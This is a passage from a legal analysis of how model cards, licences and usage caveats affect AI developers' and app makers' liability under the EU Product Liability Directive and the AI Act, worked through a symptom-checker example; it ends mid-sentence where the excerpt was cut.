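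Information is not a product either, and this may be a bigger obstacle for the patient. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong medical advice in an article fell outside product liability. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, thinks such advice should remain outside it under the new Directive, and so should a smartphone app's wrong advice about edible mushrooms.

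The symptom-checker firm would surely compare its product to the mushroom app. But Wagner also suggests limiting the exclusion to "pure information", and a symptom checker generates an answer from what the patient typed rather than just displaying a text that somebody wrote. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". No court has yet ruled on this under the new Directive.

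### When and where the rules apply

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, so neither the new Directive nor the one it replaces covered products placed on the market that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Products released before the cut-off stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. Most of the models discussed so far came out before then. It is unclear whether a new download of an old model counts as a new product. An app that a firm launches in 2027 is a new product even if the model inside it dates from 2024, so the firm could be under the new rules while the model's developer is still under the old ones.

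A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and an injured person generally can't sue a company under the directive alone. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states look likely to miss it. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only initial steps, and five with no known public progress.

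Germany has since joined the first group. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the German parliament passed a new law on 8 October, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026) records an Italian parliamentary committee hearing experts on a draft decree in mid-September.

France may take much longer to adopt the new rules. Michot and Kristensen (2026) point out in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* that France took more than ten years to adopt the 1985 directive. They expect French courts to interpret existing law in light of the new rules in the meantime.

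### How a caveat affects whether a product is defective

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, labelling and instructions for use. A model card or a notice in an app is therefore relevant, and a clear statement that a model can't assess symptoms may lower the level of safety the public is entitled to expect from it.

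The court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this includes a product's ordinary use, as determined by its design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Asking a general-purpose model about chest pain probably meets both descriptions. Misuse also counts if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances.

Recital 31 deals most directly with caveats. It states that warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. For the same reason, a model card that warns of every possible failure would give its author little protection.

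This leaves open what makes a product "otherwise defective", and national courts have answered differently. Wagner argues that a court can't judge a design without comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Germany's highest civil court takes this approach, while its French counterpart has refused to weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits. In Germany, the patient would want to show how little it would have cost the developer to train the model to recommend emergency care. A French court might pay more attention to what people expect of a health app.

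Wagner also counts a failure to warn as a type of defect, so a developer may be liable for omitting an important warning. Even if the developer includes the warning, it may still be liable for the danger.

These rules give developers less reason to keep their caveats vague. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. A developer that had measured a 9% error rate on chest pain might have to hand over the results even if it had never published them.

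A developer also gains little protection by not testing. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, but what the developer itself knew is irrelevant. Some countries don't allow this defence. Finland, for example, plans to keep excluding it, according to Reed Smith.

### Who can lose protection, and who can agree to pay

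Article 13 of the Directive lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. If the app had told the patient in large letters to call an ambulance for chest pain, and the patient had ignored the warning, the court might reduce the award. A warning in the model card couldn't have this effect, because the patient never saw it.

The upstream developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the firm that ignored its model card, because Article 12 allows an injured person to claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage. Under Article 13, it also can't reduce its liability by blaming an outsider, such as a hobbyist who uploaded a copy of the model without its card, if a defect also contributed to the harm.

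Liability disclaimers also fail, because Article 15 requires member states to ensure that liability to the injured person is not "limited or excluded by a contractual provision". This resembles the American rule on disclaimers for personal injury, but it will be binding law throughout the EU once every state has adopted it. National law can't limit liability either, so member states must abolish caps such as Germany's old €85 million limit.

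Disclaimers can still work between companies. Under national law, a company that has paid the patient can seek some of the money from the others that are liable, which is known as a right of recourse. The Directive expressly allows a small software supplier to avoid such a claim if the manufacturer that uses its software has waived the right by contract. A supplier is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, though a subsidiary of a large group doesn't normally qualify. The supplier must have been small when it placed the software on the market, so it keeps its protection if it grows later.

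A start-up that publishes a model would be unwise to assume that an "as is" clause counts as such a waiver. The firm building on the model must have agreed to give up recourse, and many such firms never see the licence, let alone accept it. Whether a larger developer can secure the same protection depends on national law. None of this affects the patient's own claim.

### When the model is a component

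The firm that sells the symptom checker is the easiest company to sue because it is the app's manufacturer and is also liable for defects in the components it builds in, including the model. The patient may also be able to sue the model's developer, but Article 8 is ambiguous. It makes the maker of a defective component liable if somebody integrated the component into a product "within the manufacturer's control" and it made that product defective, but it doesn't specify which manufacturer.

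Wagner reads the control requirement as referring to the component's maker, and summarises the principle as "No control, no liability". He applies it to suppliers of digital services when customers connect to those services without the supplier's consent. If a court extended the principle to models, a developer whose licence forbids medical use could contest liability for a symptom checker by arguing that it never consented to that use, whereas a developer that chose Apache 2.0 has consented to almost any use.

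The text of the Directive better supports the view that the control belongs to the maker of the finished product. Article 4 defines control to include a manufacturer integrating a component into its product, as the symptom-checker firm did, or agreeing to its integration. Recital 36 would also let an injured person claim from a component's maker when the finished product's maker had no control over the integration, as long as the component is itself a product. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the developer consented.

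Article 11 gives developers better defences. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design, much as under the American component rule. Nor is it liable if the defect probably arose after it released the model, for example because the firm's fine-tuning erased safe behaviour. A caveat could support the design defence by showing that the firm chose a component its maker considered unsuitable.

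The defence that a defect arose after release is narrower for software the developer still controls, including software it can update. This mainly affects hosted models, because a developer can't update copies that other people have downloaded.

### The exemption for open-source software

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting a model on an open repository isn't commercial in itself, and the recitals generally treat supply by non-profit organisations as non-commercial. But the rules cover products that a business supplies, even when it charges nothing for them.

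A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, and the software's author is not. Wagner stresses that the exemption protects non-commercial developers rather than a type of software. If EleutherAI, a non-profit, released a model like GPT-J in 2027, it would have a strong claim to the exemption, but Chai would have no claim for a commercial app built on that model.

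Meta, Google and Alibaba are harder to classify. They give away model weights, but free models can promote a company's paid services. A court would probably call this commercial, though the Directive has no specific test for it. (The AI Act has a separate open-source exemption with its own conditions.)

Turning a caveat into a licence restriction might weaken a developer's claim to the open-source exemption. Recital 14 describes open-source licences as letting anyone run, copy and change the software, and a licence that forbids medical use doesn't fit that description. A non-commercial developer would probably still avoid liability, because only commercial supply counts as making a product available on the market.

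Gating a download could also create a legal risk. The same recital treats supply as commercial if the supplier gets personal data in return and uses it for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Read literally, this could include a university that collects names and email addresses to screen out medical users. A court may well not go that far, but simply putting a warning in the model card avoids the risk.

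### The symptom checker with two different developers

Suppose the firm launches its symptom checker in Germany in January 2027, using a model released that month. A university laboratory developed the model, published it under Apache 2.0 and earns nothing from it. The model card is marked "research only, not for medical use". If a court accepts that the app is a defective product, the firm must compensate the patient, regardless of the model card or the app's own terms.

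The laboratory is not liable under the Directive, and wouldn't be even if its card had contained no caveat or had recommended the model to doctors. The patient could still sue the laboratory for negligence under ordinary German law, where the wording of the card might matter. If the firm has closed, this may be the patient's only claim. Member states may set up compensation schemes for people in this position, but they don't have to.

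EU legislation would do little to help with that negligence claim. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Suppose a company had released the same model, with the same card, to attract customers to its cloud service. The patient could sue both this developer and the firm behind the app. If the model itself was defective and the firm had no money, the patient could collect the full amount from the developer. The developer would cite its card as part of the model's presentation and blame the app's design. The patient would answer that medical questions are a foreseeable use and that a warning doesn't cure a defect.

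The developer might win if experts showed that its original model told people with chest pain to call an ambulance and that the firm's fine-tuning removed this behaviour. That evidence would help the developer more than the card would. If the developer lost and the firm could still pay, the developer could try to recover the money from the firm, whose decision to ignore the card could count heavily against it in that claim.

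The card is identical in both versions. The developer's commercial status determines whether it needs a defence under the Directive in the first place.

### Caveats that consumer law demands

The firm's terms with the patient also have to comply with consumer law. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, unfair standard terms don't bind consumers. The directive lists terms that exclude a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury as potentially unfair. In the United Kingdom, a business can't exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. British product liability law is unchanged for now, but Michot and Kristensen note that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting on changes.

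Consumer law can also require a caveat. EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid businesses to leave out important information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek on suspicion that it had not warned users clearly and prominently enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. DeepSeek promised to improve its warnings, and in January 2026 the authority announced that it had made the promises binding and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

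The case concerned what DeepSeek told users of its own service, not what it told people who download its weights. A firm that builds a consumer chatbot on those weights deals with the public itself, so it has to give its own warnings. A warning that satisfies the Italian authority wouldn't protect either company from a product liability claim if the chatbot were defective and injured someone.

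## The EU AI Act: excluded uses and high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties to meet before anyone gets hurt, whereas product liability law compensates a patient after an injury. Regulators enforce these duties with fines. Because the Act is a regulation, it binds companies directly, without each member state having to pass its own version. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider has written about it. The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A caveat can therefore achieve more under the Act than in a product liability case, because it can help keep a system out of the high-risk rules altogether.

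### Intended purpose

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product. In the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit.

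On both routes, much depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A provider can't choose which of these count, so if the manual rules out medical use and an advertisement shows a doctor using the product, both are evidence of the intended purpose.

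Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both normal use and such misuse. But under these definitions, misuse alone doesn't make a system high-risk. An office assistant doesn't become a medical product just because people predictably ask it about chest pain, though in a product liability case the predictability of those questions could count heavily against its maker.

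Providers thus have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in writing. Adding a sentence to the terms of service takes almost no effort, while a high-risk system needs risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment before sale.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, confirmed that the provider's wording matters but limited its effect. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and under a recital, the provider determines that purpose. But a component whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its provider wrote.

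### When the high-risk rules start

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Legislators said they acted because technical standards and national authorities were late. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

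Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers units sold later, if the provider sold or put into service the first unit of the same design before the rules started. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a high-risk product in 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. But few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

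### What the Commission expects of an exclusion

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under paragraphs 10 to 14, which cover intended purpose, providers should describe a system's functions and envisaged use unambiguously. If they intend it for several contexts, they should describe each one.

Paragraph 12 is the most important for caveats. Under it, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the system will be high-risk. This applies especially when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The Commission would look at contracts, usage policies, terms of service, manuals and advertising.

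The provider has to describe any limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote the excluded use.

Suppose a start-up sells an office assistant whose terms forbid using it to select job applicants, but a video on its website shows a manager ranking CVs with it. The exclusion would fail because of the video. If the start-up deleted the video and repeated the exclusion in its manual and sales material, it would have a good argument that the assistant was not high-risk. A customer who then used it to rank applicants would be acting against its intended purpose and could take on a provider's duties.

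The Commission's approach is open to challenge because it infers intention from a provider's silence about a use. The Act distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse, but paragraph 12 of the guidelines uses foreseeability to decide what a provider intended. This is fair for a product sold as an assistant for everything, since "everything" includes medicine and recruitment. It is harder to justify for a product whose maker described a few ordinary office tasks and never thought to mention recruitment. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

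The paragraph is also lenient because it concerns what a provider communicates and doesn't expressly require the system to refuse the excluded tasks. Henderson and Lemley found that models whose terms restricted professional advice gave it anyway. A provider whose documents consistently exclude ranking applicants might likewise keep an assistant out of the high-risk category even if it would rank them for anyone who asked.

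Providers assess their own systems, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. An authority may therefore not examine an exclusion until the product has been on sale for some time.

### What this means for general-purpose assistants

Lawyers agree that the draft isn't binding but differ over how a company should respond. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the draft to influence how regulators assess individual systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it. On that view, the company behind a general-purpose assistant should treat paragraph 12 as the working rule, and either exclude high-risk uses everywhere or prepare to comply with the high-risk duties.

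Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, leaves more room for disagreement, advising that a company can depart from the guidelines if it documents the reasons for its classification. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons instead expects companies to resolve remaining ambiguities by talking to the authorities. Such talks may suit a large company with a regulatory team, but a start-up that adapts someone else's assistant would probably prefer a definite answer.

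Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) says that the draft's broad interpretation of the test for regulated products covers more systems than businesses may have assumed. It also says that the Act's exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk will probably be narrower than many providers anticipate. If so, an assistant's provider would be unwise to rely on that exception as a fallback if its exclusion of high-risk uses fails.

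The final guidelines may change some of this. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy, promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which divides duties between companies in a supply chain. *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (MLex, 2025) lists these among the documents planned for 2026. Neither set seems to have appeared in final form by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that another document on that list, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, was still a draft in late November.

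### When a builder becomes the provider

A company that changes someone else's AI system can become its provider in the eyes of the law. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, gives three ways for this to happen:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
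- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The company then has all the duties of a provider. Only the rule on names and trademarks allows for contracts that allocate the duties differently. Under a separate rule, the manufacturer of a regulated product is the provider of a high-risk safety component if the component reaches the market with the product and under the manufacturer's name.

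The change of purpose matters most for caveats. A manager who ranks job applicants with an office assistant is using it for a purpose its provider excluded, and the manager's employer may have to meet duties written for software companies. If so, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. In this case the Act moves responsibility to the party that departed from the stated purpose, much as people who rely on caveats say it should.

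The new provider can rarely meet those duties without help, because it has to document how others designed and tested the system. Cobbe and colleagues saw this difficulty in the draft Act. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to cooperate closely, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The July 2026 amendments specify that, where relevant, the original provider must hand over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing and validation.

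These disclosures are better than those in most model cards. A builder could ask for the results behind a phrase such as "may produce inaccurate output", and the original provider could be fined for refusing, because the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Trade secrets are still protected, so the two companies may disagree about how much the provider has to reveal.

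### A caveat that ends the duty to cooperate

Article 25(2) does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The amended text adds that such a provider has no obligation to cooperate with new providers or hand over documentation.

This exemption is the Act's clearest example of a caveat that removes a duty. The new provider must still meet every requirement for a high-risk system, but it loses its right under this provision to the information it needs. The exemption may also discourage disclosure, because a provider that has measured how often its system fails on medical questions can rule out high-risk uses and keep the measurements to itself.

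There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Without it, a company that never wanted to enter medicine could have to share its documentation with any firm that ignored its instructions. The exemption may also protect the public indirectly, because a firm that can't get the documentation may be unable to pass the required assessment and would do better to choose a system whose provider supports medical use. But the public gets this protection only if the firm has the system assessed. A firm that skips the assessment can sell its product until an authority notices, and it knows less about the product's weaknesses than it would have with the original provider's help.

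The exemption is also oddly drafted. It excludes the whole paragraph, including the rule that the original provider stops being the provider once someone else takes over. Read literally, a company that gave the caveat would still be the provider after a takeover, while a company that gave no caveat would not. A court would probably reject this reading, because the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation.

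It isn't settled how clear the caveat must be. "Not for medical use" covers only one field, so it might not protect the provider if a builder turns the system into a recruitment tool. "Research only" is broader but doesn't mention high-risk systems. If the Commission applies the same standard as in its draft on classification, a provider will also need to keep its advertising consistent with the exclusion. The Commission's guidelines on Article 25 could resolve how clear the caveat must be.

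### Models and systems

The exemption probably does not help the developer of an open-weight model, because it covers a provider that has placed an AI *system* on the market. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights has placed a model on the market, so it appears to have no duty under Article 25(2) for the exemption to remove.

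A finished chatbot built on the model, however, is a system. If the same company also offers one, it would owe cooperation to a firm that turned the chatbot into a high-risk product, unless the company had clearly ruled out that change. The same exclusion could therefore have a legal effect in the chatbot's terms but none in the model card.

Article 25(4) places a different duty on suppliers of models. The provider of a high-risk system and a third party whose components it uses must have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply, and made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to the same fines. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for these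 agreements.

People who share tools, services, processes or components with the public under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement, unless what they share is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption covers the developer of a small open-source program that removes noise from recordings, but not the developer of a large language model, even one released under Apache 2.0. Whisper might qualify for the exemption, since OpenAI released it under a permissive licence and it does little except transcribe and translate speech.

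As under the Product Liability Directive, the developer of a narrow model might lose the open-source exemption by putting "not for medical use" in the licence instead of the model card. (General-purpose models have separate documentation duties, with an open-source exception of their own.)

Written agreements seem hard to apply to downloaded models. A developer whose model has millions of downloads can't negotiate with each builder, and may never learn that one of them has made a high-risk product. A licence that users accept with a click might serve as the agreement, but it would have to specify the help a builder can expect, and most current licences mainly disclaim responsibility.

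Article 25(4) also contains no exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses. Under its wording, the test is whether someone has used the model in a high-risk system, regardless of what the developer wanted. This weakens any argument by a developer that it never supplied its model for the forbidden purpose. Still, a regulator would struggle to justify fining a developer for having no agreement with a firm it had never heard of. A dispute is more likely to arise when the firm asks for an agreement and the developer refuses, citing its model card.

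### The symptom checker under the AI Act

The firm that sells the symptom checker developed the app and markets it under its own name, so it is the provider without Article 25 having to make it one. The app's intended purpose comes from the firm's description, and an app that tells people what to do about chest pain is hard to describe as non-medical. A line in its terms saying the app "is not medical advice" would fail for the same reason as the office assistant's exclusion, because the rest of the product promotes the use that the line disclaims.

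The app would probably need an outside assessment as a medical device, which would make it high-risk from August 2028. If the firm also intends it for emergency triage, a use listed in Annex III, the earlier date of December 2027 could apply. If the app launched in Germany in January 2027, before both dates, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply until the firm significantly changed its design. Medical device law would still apply from the first day.

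If the firm instead launches the app in September 2028, it has to manage the risks of a model whose training it never saw and document its system well enough for an outside body to check. The firm would have these duties even if the model card didn't say "research only, not for medical use." That line also doesn't release the developer from anything under Article 25(2), because the developer supplied a model rather than an AI system.

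The firm lacks a written agreement with the developer. It could ask for one, along with the developer's test results on medical questions. If the developer refused, the firm would be in a weak position to complain about a breach of Article 25(4), because it had ignored the model card. But Article 25(4) gives the developer no clear right to refuse. It would be sensible for the firm to choose another model before building anything.

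The result would change if the developer had released a complete chatbot and the firm had turned it into the symptom checker. The firm would then have changed the chatbot's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The developer would have to tell the firm about known failures, including a test in which the chatbot wrongly advised rest in 9% of chest pain cases. But Article 25 would not require the developer to share that figure if it had clearly stated that the chatbot was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

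Neither version directly benefits the patient, because Article 25 divides duties between companies and leaves compensation to other laws. A regulator could order the firm to correct or withdraw the app, which would protect later patients.

### A ban that a written prohibition can't satisfy

The newest prohibition in the AI Act, in Article 5, has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* counts this as the ninth prohibited practice. Prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

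The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI's acceptable use policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok produced the images until X restricted the feature.

Under the new rules, a provider may not place on the market a system intended to make such material. A system not intended for this purpose is also banned if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material from being made, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others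 report.

The recitals list usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. But the Act requires technical safety measures as well as other safeguards, so a ban in an acceptable use policy isn't enough by itself. The measures have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider would need test results to show this.

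A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. Someone who uses a poorly protected image generator to draw landscapes doesn't break the ban, even though the provider may have had no right to sell the system. If a user makes an abusive image with such a system, both are responsible, the user for making the image and the provider for leaving out the safeguards.

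According to the recitals, the provider of a system intended to make lawful intimate images with the consent of the people shown should distribute it with appropriate means of reliably collecting and demonstrating that consent. A rule in the system's terms is therefore not enough. A checkbox where users declare that they have permission would be weak evidence, since a person making abusive images would tick it too.

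The ban also covers open-source systems, but under the recitals, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how the system was released. A company can't fix copies that other people already hold, but it can build in protection before release. The filter in the first Stable Diffusion would probably not be enough today, because users could switch it off without significant technical modification.

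A developer that publishes only the weights of an image model could also argue that the ban does not apply to it, because the ban, like Article 25(2), covers systems, not models. If a regulator accepted this argument, whoever built the model into an app would have to add the safeguards, and a line in the model card forbidding sexual images would not replace them. Neither the Commission nor a court has yet ruled on this argument under the new ban.

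## The EU AI Act: duties of model developers

Chapter V of the AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many systems. These duties apply whatever uses the provider's model card forbids. A developer that publishes only weights can argue that most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems don't apply to it, because it has released a model and not a system, but Chapter V leaves less room for that argument.

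The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this chapter. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rough test, it treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and the model can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a written prompt. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the category even if its training exceeded that threshold. OpenAI therefore probably has none of these duties for Whisper, its speech transcription model.

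The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then, including all the Llama models discussed so far, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What every provider owes

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to produce four things:

- technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, for the EU's AI Office and national authorities to request
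- information for downstream developers who intend to build the model into their own systems
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Annex XI sets the minimum content of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII does the same for the information for builders. Both require a general description of the model, including the tasks it is intended to perform (point 1(a)), "the acceptable use policies applicable" (point 1(b)) and the licence.

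A developer that has a policy therefore has to tell builders about it, not just leave it on a website they never see. Alibaba leaves its policy for the Qwen models on such a website, and would have to tell builders about the policy for any Qwen model that doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. But the word "applicable" suggests that a developer without a policy doesn't have to write one.

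The information for builders must also help them understand what the model can and can't do. This duty has no exception for builders planning a use the developer has ruled out. Under Article 25, by contrast, a clear enough caveat can end the developer's duty to help someone who turns a finished system into a high-risk one.

The documentation for authorities must include evaluation results, so if the developer in the symptom-checker case had measured the 9% error rate on chest pain, it would have to include that figure. Annex XII doesn't list evaluation results, so the developer could claim that a general sentence about unreliable medical answers is enough for the firm. The firm could reply that such a sentence is too vague for anyone to understand the model's limitations. No court has decided how much detail a builder can demand.

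### Keeping a model out of Europe

A company that uploads a general-purpose model to a public hub for direct download in the EU has placed it on the market there, according to the European Commission. That company is the model's provider. Neither the hub nor a firm that builds an app on the model becomes the model's provider, although the firm may be the provider of its app.

The result can change if the developer supplies the model outside the EU. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to another American company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission treats the model as having entered the EU market with the app, and the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the app's maker becomes the model's provider instead.

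A "not for the EU market" caveat shifts more responsibility than any other caveat in the guidelines, because it could end the developer's role as the model's provider. The app's maker would then owe documentation for a model it didn't train, and would have to get the facts from the developer that had excluded the EU. The guidelines reduce the duties of companies that modify a model, but they offer no such relief here. A developer that only excludes a use, such as medical use, remains the provider.

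The developer's position is much less clear if it writes the exclusion into a licence but leaves the files where anyone in Europe can download them. The guidelines discuss the exclusion only for models first supplied outside the EU. On a strict reading, a developer whose upload is open to Europeans is already the provider, even with the exclusion in its licence.

The developer can reasonably argue that it did not offer the model on the EU market. The guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, under which an online offer reaches the EU market if it targets people there. It isn't enough that they can open the page. An offer that expressly excludes people in the EU is hard to describe as targeting them. The argument would be stronger if the developer also blocked downloads from the EU, and weaker if it could see thousands of European downloads and did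 nothing.

Meta's exclusion for its multimodal Llama models looks too narrow to pass the test. It exempts end users of finished products, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and sell it to Germans without breaking the clause. The clause excludes some European licensees but not the European market, so Meta probably remains the provider of the model in that app. Meta would have a better argument against a German company that built the same app, because the licence gave that company no rights.

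Exclusions can also disappear when people copy a model. A European firm that downloads a relabelled copy might become the provider of the underlying model without knowing that anyone had excluded the EU. The guidelines don't deal with this case. They cover only the AI Act, so a successful exclusion wouldn't settle who has to compensate an injured patient.

### Research-only licences and the open-source exemption

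The Act exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from preparing technical documentation, supplying information to those who build on the model, or appointing a representative, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. These providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only and non-commercial licences do not qualify. A developer that adds such a restriction to try to limit its responsibility therefore takes on duties it could have avoided by using Apache 2.0.

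A "research only" caveat in the licence forfeits the open-source exemption. If the developer instead uses an Apache licence and puts the caveat in the model card, the exemption should survive, because the caveat doesn't withdraw any of the permissions in the licence. Developers who want the exemption therefore have a reason to put the caveat in the model card, where it is harder to enforce.

A developer might also argue that the Act does not cover a research-only model. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and only supply in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing a model on the market. Either argument could work for a university that shares a model with other laboratories, but both are much weaker for a company with a cloud business. The Commission also gives a research-only licence as an example of one that loses the exemption,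 which implies that the Act imposes duties on some developers who use such licences.

A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but the European Commission's guidelines allow specific terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph of the guidelines, which allows no restrictions on use except those about attribution and sharing under similar terms. The passage on safety is more specific, so a developer can reasonably rely on it, though a court might disagree.

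A ban on diagnosing patients without a regulator's approval would probably be proportionate. A ban on all medical use is harder to defend, since it would stop a clinic from using the model to reword a notice of its opening hours. Some behavioural-use licences prohibit any activity that presents a risk of bodily harm, and that clause may not be specific enough.

| Term or practice | Effect on the exemption |
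|---|---|
| Research-only or non-commercial licence | Lost |
| Extra licence needed above a number of users | Lost |
| Ban on redistributing the model | Lost |
| Exclusion of people by country of origin | Probably lost |
| Duty to credit the developer | Kept |
| Specific and proportionate safety restriction | Probably kept |
| Optional paid support | Kept |
| Identity checks solely for security | Kept |
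| Collecting users' data for commercial gain | Lost |

Llama's licence does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, whether or not its safety rules are acceptable, because the largest companies need separate permission from Meta. Companies that give a model away to attract customers to optional paid services can still qualify. The Act is more generous here than EU product liability law, which usually does not exempt free software that a business supplies for commercial reasons.

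To qualify for the exemption, the developer must also publish information about the model's use, including its capabilities and limitations, which helps builders. An Apache licence alone is therefore not enough. Many of the model cards in the surveys had no section on limitations. A general-purpose model with such a card would have a weak claim to the exemption unless the developer had published the information elsewhere.

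### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

The European Commission considers someone who modifies a general-purpose model to be the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose the symptom-checker firm starts from a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The threshold is then 10²⁴. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the original could be a model with 33 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

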